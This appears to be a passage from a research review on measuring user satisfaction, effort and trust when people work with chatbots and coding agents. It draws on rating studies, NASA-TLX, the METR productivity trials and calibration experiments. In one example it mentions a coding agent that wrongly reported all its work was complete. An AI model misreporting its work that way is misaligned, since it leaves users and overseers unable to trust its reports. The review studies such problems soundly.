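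Siro and colleagues also found some support for giving the last reply extra weight. A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than earlier turns did, and about 11% of the raters' comments mentioned success at the end. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Paid workers chatted with one of four chatbots, marked each reply and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5. Their marks for later replies tended to predict the final rating better than their marks for early ones, perhaps because they remembered the end best.

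In the search study, by contrast, predictions improved when the early turns had more weight. This may be because people searching for information often ask their main question first, while people looking for a film succeed when they accept a suggestion, usually near the end. The search users had also just reviewed every turn in order, which would have refreshed their memory of the early ones. These studies support weighting turns differently, but none supports using the last reply alone.

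None of the three studies tested the peak-and-end rule directly. Late replies carried extra weight in two of them, which fits the "end" half of the rule. The "peak" half has less support, at least if the peak is the worst moment. Chu and colleagues got better predictions when they replaced the grades 0 to 4 with 1, 4, 4, 20 and 60 points, so that one excellent reply could outweigh several poor ones. The improvement was only about one percentage point, and they suspect that low grades from third-party raters were less reliable than high ones.

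Choosing better weights does not solve the problem. Siro and colleagues predicted the overall ratings using regression, which finds the weights that fit the data best. The ratings of replies for relevance and interest accounted for 58% of the variation in the overall ratings. Four questions about the whole conversation, such as whether the recommender had completed the task, accounted for 83%, and adding the reply ratings raised this only to 84%. A halo effect may have inflated the 83% figure, since the raters answered the four questions and gave the overall rating together.

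### Users and third-party raters

In the search study, the choice of rater mattered much more than the rule for combining turn ratings. With third-party ratings, the conversation with the higher mean was the one the user preferred in 66.5% of pairs, 20 percentage points lower than with the user's own ratings. The best of the more elaborate methods improved on the mean by less than 4 points with third-party ratings and less than 2 with users' ratings. Part of the 20-point gap must arise because users rated the turns just before they rated the whole conversation, but third-party raters also disagreed with users about individual turns.

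Chu and colleagues had nine third-party raters, in groups of three, read the conversations and try to rate them as the user would. Each group's middle rating matched the user's exactly for 39% of turns and 33% of sessions. Merging the top two grades, which people found hard to tell apart, raised these figures to 68% and 62%. The raters were therefore somewhat better at judging turns than sessions. A reader can judge a turn by comparing the question with the answer, but a session rating also depends on how much the user wanted and how patient she was.

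Revision and discussion brought the raters only slightly closer to the users. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For sessions, kappa rose from −0.13 at the start to 0.96 after the raters revised their ratings and discussed the remaining differences. But exact matches with the users' session ratings rose only from 33% to 36% over two rounds of revision, and the raters' merged ratings matched the user's preference between two sessions in about 71% of cases both at the start and after the discussion. High agreement among third-party raters is therefore weak evidence that their ratings reflect the user's experience.

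In 33 conversations, the two sides' ratings differed by at least two grades. When users gave the lower rating and a reason for it, their most common complaint was that replies were too short to be useful. Two users complained that replies came too slowly, a delay that someone reading the transcript doesn't experience.

The gap can be even larger in spoken conversations. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) studied a chatbot that people talked to through Amazon's Alexa. Third-party raters marked each reply as appropriate or not. The average of these marks correlated at 0.50 with the same raters' scores for whole conversations, but at only 0.16 with the users' own scores.

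The users' reactions were a better guide. The researchers used software to estimate how positive each user's next remark was, based on the words and tone of voice. The averages of these estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' own scores. The method may work less well for typed sessions, because text carries no tone of voice. When the researchers tried using words alone, the software treated a plain "no" as negative even when the user was just answering the chatbot's question.

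### Five rating methods from 2022

Researchers knew before ChatGPT that the way they collected ratings could change which chatbot scored higher. Smith and colleagues compared five methods. In two, a worker chatted with one model and rated either each reply or the whole conversation at the end. In the third, the worker saw a reply from each of two models after every message and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the last two, workers read a pair of finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. One of these methods used conversations between a person and a model, and the other used conversations a model had held with itself.

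The researchers tested a version of the chatbot BlenderBot against three variants that they expected to be worse. One had no minimum reply length, one was about thirty times smaller, and one had no training on dialogue. A more sensitive method should give the full version a higher share of wins. On the question of which chatbot people would prefer, the results were:

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
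|---|---|---|---|
| One model, each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One model, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Two models, each reply | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two models, whole conversation with a person | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two models, whole conversation with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |

Methods that compared two models side by side were best at detecting the difference in length, probably because it was easy to see. Choosing between replies was best at distinguishing the full version from the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. The 93% partly reflects the counting method, which measures the share of conversations in which the full version won more replies, leaving out the first reply. Counting every reply separately gives 80%, still the highest figure in its column.

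The table doesn't separate the effect of rating whole conversations from the effect of who rated them. Workers who compared two whole conversations had taken part in neither, and Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsensical replies stand out less to a reader than to someone taking part in the chat. Choosing between replies has a different drawback, because the worker discards the worse reply before it can affect the rest of the conversation. The result is a conversation that neither model would have produced alone. If the organiser had been offered two venues and had noticed the stairs at one, she would have picked the other and carried on.

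When the researchers averaged the ratings of single replies with the final rating of the same conversation, they could tell models apart slightly sooner than with the final rating alone.

### The case for rating single turns

Some researchers think the session is the wrong unit to rate. They worry that an overall score dilutes the turns that mattered most. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* also points out that users' aims shift during a conversation. It objects to grading replies by one general standard, because a short answer can please one user and disappoint another.

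The study used 6,474 turns from conversations in Chinese, in which 90 users planned meals, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill. The users had rated each turn from 1 to 5. To predict a user's ratings on a new task, the language model Qwen3-8B first summarised that user's standards from their rated conversations on other tasks, including what separated a 3 from a 4.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best automatic judge that had no information about the user. But reusing the user's rating of a similar past turn gave 0.33, so much of the advantage may come from information about how generously each person rates. The summaries helped more in finding turns that users disliked. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the model with summaries reached 0.37, compared with 0.24 for reusing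 past ratings.

The researchers then had several newer models write replacements for the same 300 replies, and used Qwen3-8B to predict how the users would have rated them. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest predicted ratings, ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This ranking is provisional because the predictions have a correlation of 0.36 with users' ratings, and so account for only about 13% of the variation in them. Averaging over 300 replies reduces random errors, but it would not remove a consistent bias in the predictions toward one model's style.

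The replacement replies also had no effect on later turns. A model that moved the conference to a building with stairs would lose points only for that reply, not for the eight later replies that planned around the building.

The benchmark did not test whether session scores dilute important turns. In the organiser's case, the dilution came from averaging. She would have called the session a failure if asked, though perhaps only days later, after a visit to the venue revealed the stairs. But her verdict would not have identified the twelfth reply as the problem.

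### Replies on their own and in a conversation

Models answer differently in the middle of a conversation, which is another reason not to build a session score out of separate replies. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same questions twice, once on their own and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages on related subjects. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's two answers. If the conversation made no difference, the answer given within it would win half the time.

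It won less than half the time for nine of the ten models, including Olmo 3.1 32B (34%), GPT-5 Chat (40%) and GPT-5.2 (48%). The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53%. In the simulations that split instructions across several turns, models had to piece the task together. Here every question made sense by itself, so the models did worse even when they didn't need anything from earlier turns.

The judge may have exaggerated the gap, because its prompt was designed for single questions and this comparison did not correct for answer length. A model could have lost for giving a shorter answer that sensibly left out what the conversation had already covered. The earlier replies came from GPT-4, not the model under test, so the study did not measure how models perform after their own mistakes. Training can narrow the gap. After Graf and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial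 conversations, its win rate rose from 30% to 43%.

Evaluators often don't test whether a chatbot remembers earlier messages, even when it was built for long conversations. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) identifies eight studies of such systems. Four graded the accuracy of replies, and three looked at psychological outcomes or users' experience. None evaluated the continuity of the conversation or whether the chatbot retained what the patient had said, and six did not describe how it kept track of earlier messages. If a patient mentions at the start that she takes a blood thinner and the chatbot later suggests aspirin for a headache, a grader who sees only the later question and answer may find nothing wrong.

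### Costs that a side-by-side vote misses

Many model rankings rest on votes between two answers. Such a vote can be useful for comparing the answers but reveals nothing about a cost that both of them share. Let *q* be how good an answer seems to the user and *c* the cost of a delay that affects both answers. A common model of voting makes the chance that answer A wins depend only on the difference in value between the two:

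$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}, \qquad u_A-u_B=(q_A-c)-(q_B-c)=q_A-q_B$$

A slowdown that affects both models equally cancels out when users vote between them. If both models took twice as long to reply, the expected votes would stay the same, but some users might give up and leave.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found this pattern on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and can vote for the better answer. They studied 324,029 conversations and used the delays that occur when a model's provider is busy to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of longer answers or harder questions.

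Slower answers did not detectably gain or lose votes. The estimated effect of doubling the time ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so a moderate penalty is still possible. The delays in this test differed between the two answers and may not have cancelled out as they do in the formula. But visitors have to wait for the slower answer before they can compare the two in full, whichever model wrote it, so the wait does not affect only the slow model.

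About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations in which users saw one model at a time.

Even a rating of a single reply can depend on how the reply appears on the screen as well as on its text. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored reply and showed it almost at once, while new replies appeared gradually. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

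The number of follow-up questions can reflect a drawback shared by the replies being compared, but it is hard to interpret without knowing why people ask them. In the search study, satisfied users had slightly longer conversations than dissatisfied ones. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for programming conversations, where satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users spent more of their messages correcting errors. On compar:IA, visitors who received slow replies probably didn't leave because the answers were better, since the delays came from busy providers. But the logs don't record whether those visitors were annoyed or had run out of time.

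## Users' reports of goals and strain checked against task records

Researchers who collect both a user's account of a session and a record of what happened often find that the two do not match.

### Success measured against an answer key

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) combines users' reports with task records for systems that people speak to, such as train timetable services. Each participant receives a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan. The researchers write a key listing the facts the conversation should settle: Turin, Milan, evening, 8 p.m. Afterwards they compare the key with the facts the user and the system exchanged.

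They express success as kappa, which corrects the share of matching facts for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

*P(A)* is the share of facts that match the key, and *P(E)* is the share that would match by chance. In an invented example, 79.5% of the facts match for one timetable system and 59% for another, against 7.9% expected by chance. Their kappas are 0.78 and 0.56. Because kappa corrects for chance matches, researchers can compare a task with few possible answers to one with many.

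Success is only half of the framework. A conversation also has costs, such as the number of utterances, the delay before each reply and the number of *repair utterances*, which people and systems spend on clearing up misunderstandings. PARADISE combines success and costs in one formula:

$$\text{performance} = \alpha z_{\kappa} - \left(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n\right)$$

Each *z* is a measure's distance from its average in standard deviations, so seconds and utterances can go into the same sum. The first *z* is for success, and the others are for the *n* costs. Users rate their satisfaction after the conversation, and a regression fitted to those ratings gives the weights α and *w*.

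Walker and colleagues illustrate this with made-up data for 16 users. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78, and together they account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Two of the users found the right train with the same system, but one needed 10 repair utterances and the other 30. The first has a formula score of 0.83 and a satisfaction rating of 4, while the second has a score of −0.44 and a rating of 1. The highest rating in the data was 6.

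Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the records alone, which would save them the work of asking users. Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without testing them. They also point out that kappa treats all correct answers as equally good, so a system that recommends a slow local train scores as well as one that finds the express.

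With a language model, the bigger difficulty is the key, because a user's goal can change during the session. Suppose a man asks a model to plan a long weekend in Rome, learns that a transport strike falls on those days and happily settles on Turin. If the key lists Rome, his new destination counts as a misunderstanding, and kappa falls even though the session helped him. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Let Me Clarify* why such changes are normal. People may not be able to say what they mean at first, and may notice which distinctions matter only when they see their own description applied. For instance, an essay prize for "originality" could reward a new idea, an unusual style or an odd structure, and a judge may not know which she wants until she has read some entries.

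Effort also becomes harder to measure by counting turns. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared ways for 388 participants to tell a model what they wanted. Some wrote a prompt or labelled examples, and others answered questions from GPT-4. People reported that answering the questions took less effort, even though it added turns to the conversation. PARADISE counts utterances against a system. Researchers could still use its formula if they separated helpful questions from repairs, but someone would have to read each conversation to separate them. According to a review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE much less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

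### Goals without an answer key

The simplest substitute is to have the user write down her goal before the session, along with what would count as reaching it. Otherwise, she may later remember her goal as whatever the model delivered. Writing the goal down can also change the session, because a user who has just done so will probably write a better first prompt. Researchers who compare two models should therefore ask for written goals with both.

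A log of goal changes covers cases like the trip to Turin. Each time the goal changes, the user records the time, the new goal and the reason, and at the end rates the result against both the first goal and the last. The traveller might give 1 out of 5 against his first goal, Rome, and 5 against his last, Turin. A developer who drops a feature because the agent keeps breaking it could give the same two ratings. The reason is the most useful entry because it shows that the traveller changed his mind after learning something, while the developer settled for less.

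*Goal attainment scaling* turns partial success into a number. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman published it in 1968 for community mental health services, where every patient wanted something different. For each goal, someone describes five possible outcomes in advance. The expected outcome scores 0, better ones +1 and +2, and worse ones −1 and −2. With *x* for the score on each goal and *w* for its importance, the total is

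$$T = 50 + \frac{10\sum w_i x_i}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\sum w_i^2 + \rho\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}}$$

where ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually 0.3. A person who achieves exactly what she expected gets 50.

Take the developer whose coding agent wrongly reported that all its work was complete. She might have set three goals:

| Goal | Weight | Expected outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can add an address | 3 | It works on a test account | −2 |
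| She understands the old code | 1 | She can explain its main parts | +1 |
| The new form has tests | 1 | The tests cover ordinary use | 0 |

Her total is 50 − 50/√15.2, or 37.2. If all three goals had equal weight, her total would be 45.4, which looks like a mild disappointment. She needs to set the weights before the session, because afterwards she could be tempted to give more weight to whatever went well.

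A goal attainment scaling score depends heavily on the user's expectations as well as on the quality of the session. A user who expected the agent to finish everything by lunchtime gives a decent afternoon's work −1, while a more sceptical colleague gives the same work +1. A clinician who has seen many patients can set realistic levels, but few users know what is realistic for a model that came out last month.

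*Understanding user behaviors and satisfaction in LLM-assisted tasks* (Chien, Chen and Tang, 2026) covers 187 tasks that 39 students did with a language model. The students were less likely to say that a result had exceeded their expectations when they knew the topic well. They may have expected more, or they may have spotted more faults. To compare two models fairly, each user should set the levels before learning which model she will get.

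The short revised version of the *Working Alliance Inventory*, a questionnaire from psychotherapy, has 12 items in three groups: agreement on the goals of the therapy, agreement on the tasks that should lead to those goals, and the bond between client and therapist.

Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, adapted it for Fido, a Polish chatbot that helps people recognise and question distorted thoughts. Fido uses machine learning to identify what a user means and leads them through a fixed tree of exercises, so it is much more limited than a current language model. The researchers randomly assigned 81 young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to use either Fido or chapters from a self-help book for two weeks. Symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups.

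The researchers judged the goal and task items less relevant, because Fido doesn't set goals or tasks and users decide on them as they go. They therefore reported the bond score separately, which averaged 3.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.71 for the whole inventory. Since each group has four items, the goal and task items must have averaged about 2.44.

That low figure is hard to interpret. The items are based on the assumption that the partner negotiates, which Fido was not built to do. But in interviews with 16 volunteers, the most common complaint was that Fido often failed to recognise what they meant, so the scores may also reflect real failures. The chat records could have helped to settle this by showing whether the people with the lowest scores were the ones Fido had misunderstood most often, but the researchers could not link the questionnaires to the records for technical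 and ethical reasons.

The items would suit a general language model better, since it can discuss what the user wants and propose a plan. But a user and a model can agree on a goal without reaching it. In the CLUE interviews, users' answers scored higher on whether the model understood their needs than on whether it met them.

### Scoring strain with the NASA-TLX

The standard questionnaire for strain is the *NASA Task Load Index*, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people give a rating from 0 to 100 on each of six scales. In the full version, they then choose, from each of the 15 pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it.

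Suppose a lawyer has spent an afternoon correcting a model's summaries of forty contracts:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Total | 295 | 15 | 945 |

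Her weighted score is 945/15, or 63.0. Many researchers skip the 15 comparisons and take the plain average, which is 295/6, or 49.2. Most of the difference comes from physical demand, which hardly applies to someone typing at a desk. Without it, the plain average would be 58.0. A paper that reports a NASA-TLX score should therefore name the method, because the lawyer's strain looks moderate by the plain average and fairly high by the weighted score.

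The performance scale causes a different problem because it measures how well users think they did. A user who fails to reach her goal will give a worse rating, which raises her strain score even if the work was easy. Researchers who want to know whether failed sessions are also more tiring should therefore leave that scale out of the total. The frustration scale is closer to what most of them want to measure, although it doesn't separate the causes of frustration, such as a refusal, a wrong answer or a slow reply.

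Adapted versions can be even harder to interpret. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) measured workload by adding up programmers' ratings of mental demand, effort, pace, stress and confidence that the task was correct. Programmers reported less load when the assistant used tests to help them choose between code suggestions. Their ratings of mental demand and effort improved, so confidence alone doesn't explain the difference. But in another study that used this total, a tool that made people wrongly confident could appear to reduce their workload.

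### Signs of strain in a log

People fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, from memory. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a measure taken during the work. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs, three of them with help from Google's Gemini. Every three to five seconds, a small motor vibrated against the student's shoulder or arm, and the student pressed a button on one finger. People respond more slowly to the vibration when their main task takes up more of their attention.

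The students took 11.2% longer to press the button when they used Gemini. When they then answered questions about each program without Gemini, their reactions were still 6.9% slower if they had used it while reading. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not change. White and colleagues conclude that developers don't accurately perceive the mental resources they spend managing AI tools.

The result is suggestive but has other possible explanations. The students gave their ratings after the questions, so they may have been rating a part of the work that they always did alone. With 20 people, a simple comparison between the two conditions could reliably detect only a fairly large difference (Cohen's *d* of about 0.66), so a small rise in reported workload could have gone unnoticed. A slow button press also shows that someone's attention is occupied, which isn't always unpleasant.

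Few users would wear a vibrating motor at work, so researchers look for signs of strain that software can record anyway:

| Sign | How to log it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated corrections | Count the messages that reject or restate something | The user is refining her own idea |
| Restarts | Count new conversations and undone changes on the same task | She prefers a fresh conversation for each step |
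| Checking time | Time spent reading, running or testing the model's work | The result matters more than usual |

Counting these signs is better than asking users about them. Chien, Chen and Tang had the students report which prompting strategies they had used, and also coded the strategies in the submitted conversations. The students' reports often disagreed with the coding. One of the most common strategies was iterative refinement, in which the user improves a result step by step, so users may not reliably answer a question like "How often did you have to correct the model?"

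*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on checking time. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent through six small Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. After every task, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

People rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer checking than they usually did (a correlation of 0.26) and on tasks where they ran the code more often than usual (0.16). Both links are weak, and checking time accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how thorough people felt from one task to the next. Between people, there was no significant link, so someone who always reports great thoroughness may check no more than someone who reports little. Thoroughness is not quite the same as effort, but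 the findings suggest that logs and ratings should be compared within one person's sessions, using that person's average as the baseline.

Keyboard activity was a poor guide to how carefully people worked. They spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they found and fixed the hidden fault, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. Typing speed, deletions and cursor distance did not distinguish the two kinds of task. In a log of only messages and keystrokes, the most careful work would look like idleness. Heart and breathing signals from a smartwatch also did not separate tasks with hidden faults from the others, and mostly showed people settling down as the session went on.

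Researchers know less about how corrections and restarts relate to reported effort. In the programming conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, satisfaction fell as users spent more of their messages correcting errors, but users can be dissatisfied without being tired. According to a survey of a 2026 conference, *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test, which measures the burden of verifying a coding assistant's output and connects it to stress and fatigue.

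### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can badly misjudge time, even though it seems easier to report than effort. The researchers work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most developers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

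Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119, but developers believed it would have taken about 149 without AI.

The measured times were also self-reports. The developers wrote down how long they had worked on each task, and the researchers checked these times against screen recordings. The developers misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they had no way to observe. Their forecasts for individual tasks were reasonably good, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one. Users may give a useful answer when asked how long a task took, but to say how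 much time the model saved, they have to imagine doing the same work without it.

The recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. They may have given up some speed for comfort and then remembered the easier work as shorter. Becker and colleagues list this trade-off among the explanations for which their evidence is unclear. A workload questionnaire after each task could have tested the idea easily, but the trial did not include one.

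These tools are now old, and METR started a second trial with newer ones in August 2025 (METR, 2026). It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

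METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who joined.

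A reanalysis supports the suspicion that the missing tasks matter. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, and those were the tasks they were inclined to keep out of the trial.

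The time records had also become less reliable, because some developers started an agent on one task, worked on something else until it finished, and then had trouble saying how long the task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour while its user answers email, she may have spent anywhere from a few minutes to an hour on the task, depending on how often she checked on it.

METR (2026) also surveyed a broader group of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap could arise partly because people's goals change when some tasks become quicker. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of several days and truthfully report a large gain in speed, though the dashboard matters little to her project. The value figures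 may be inflated too. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

### Supervising agents that work for hours

Interviews suggest that agents have changed the kind of effort users make more clearly than the amount. Developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said they spent less effort on routine code and had moved from writing code to supervising it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), some practitioners found the new work harder. One said AI had not reduced their load, because being able to do more made them feel they had to, and because they were accountable for the results and so still checked them line by line.

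*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that approving an agent's steps is demanding because the user has to judge each decision as an expert would, while keeping in mind the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began their oversight before the agent started, while configuring it and planning the task, so a log that opens with the first message would omit part of this work.

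More frequent contact with the agent isn't an obvious remedy. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet 13 worried about subtle bugs that would get past review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists as an open question how much communication users can take before the mental load harms their judgement.

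Evidence on long runs is limited. Accounts of them come mostly from interviews, surveys and argument, while the controlled measurements come from short tasks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people took about 6 to 11 minutes on each task with a hidden fault. Tasks that short can't show how tiring it is to supervise an agent from morning until evening.

Some of the usual measures also fail on long runs. Suppose a user spends 10 minutes describing a task, and the agent then works for four hours. She checks on it twice, for 5 minutes each time, and spends 50 minutes reviewing the result. The session looks effortless in the log, which contains four turns and no corrections, but it lasted five hours and took 70 minutes of her time. A NASA-TLX score of 63 could describe either 10 or 70 minutes of hard work, so researchers need to record her active time separately and, if possible, ask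 for one rating at each milestone and another after the review.

A low strain score can mean that users skipped work they should have done. Participants spent about half as long on the Python tasks when they missed the hidden fault as when they noticed it. Some people interviewed for the same project described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked, or checking a few functions and moving on without reading the code. A questionnaire would presumably have recorded low strain for them. To tell whether the agent had spared them the work or they had skipped it, researchers would also need to know how much they checked and whether the code was right.

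## Experiments on how well users judge a model's reliability and behaviour

Whether a user who watches videos while a coding agent works is trusting it too much depends on how often the agent is right. Researchers use the word *calibration* for three different comparisons of confidence with results:

| What researchers compare | What a questionnaire can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
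| The model's stated confidence and its accuracy | Nothing, since researchers ask the model | The right answers |
| The user's trust in the model's answers and their accuracy | How likely she thinks each answer is to be right | The right answers |
| The user's confidence in her own predictions about the model and their success | Her predictions and how sure she is of each | A record of what the model then did |

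A person can do well on one comparison and badly on another. A lawyer may know that a model gets a third of its case citations wrong and still be far too sure that she can predict which requests it will decline. Her predictions about refusals are easy to check in a log, but if she predicts that the model will be warm or flattering, someone has to judge how warm or flattering it was.

### Confidence gaps and Brier scores

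Take again the user who is 90% sure of each of ten claims, six of them true. Her overconfidence of 30 percentage points is her *calibration gap*, which would be negative if she were underconfident. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between her confidence *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2 = \frac{6(0.9-1)^2+4(0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.33$$

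A perfect score is 0. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so she would have done better by admitting that she had no idea.

If she had said 60% for every claim, her gap would have been zero and her Brier score 0.24, but her answers wouldn't have separated the true claims from the false ones. The ability to tell them apart is called *discrimination*. A user who gave 90% to the six true claims and 10% to the four false ones would have a Brier score of 0.01. Researchers often measure discrimination with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

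Good calibration is of limited use without good discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model that is well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

With only ten claims, the margin of error on the 60% is about 30 points, as large as the gap. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 90 independent claims.

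Users would not need to judge a model's reliability themselves if they could rely on its stated confidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. But the degree of overconfidence varies greatly between models. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 29 points above its accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.1 points above.

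A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. On MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight models overconfident, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 60 for the others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of the 15 models was not the best calibrated. The prompt also matters, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold set with one prompt may not hold with another.

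### What users infer from an explanation

Most users never see a percentage for how likely an answer is to be right and have to judge it from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well users do this. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

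The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants did not see. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false.

They measured calibration by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band without its sign, and averaging the gaps. The 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations did worse than the internal confidence on both measures:

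| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, users | AUC, model | AUC, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users differed from the models more consistently in discrimination than in calibration. With GPT-4o mini, users' calibration error was hardly larger than the model's, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was still close to chance.

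Some of the users' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the range of internal confidence evenly, so hard ones were overrepresented. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who correctly believed that it usually gets 85% right would have looked overconfident by 22 percentage points. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was 51% on the full set and 50% on the selected questions.

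In a second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence. Longer explanations raised it but did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a statement of certainty.

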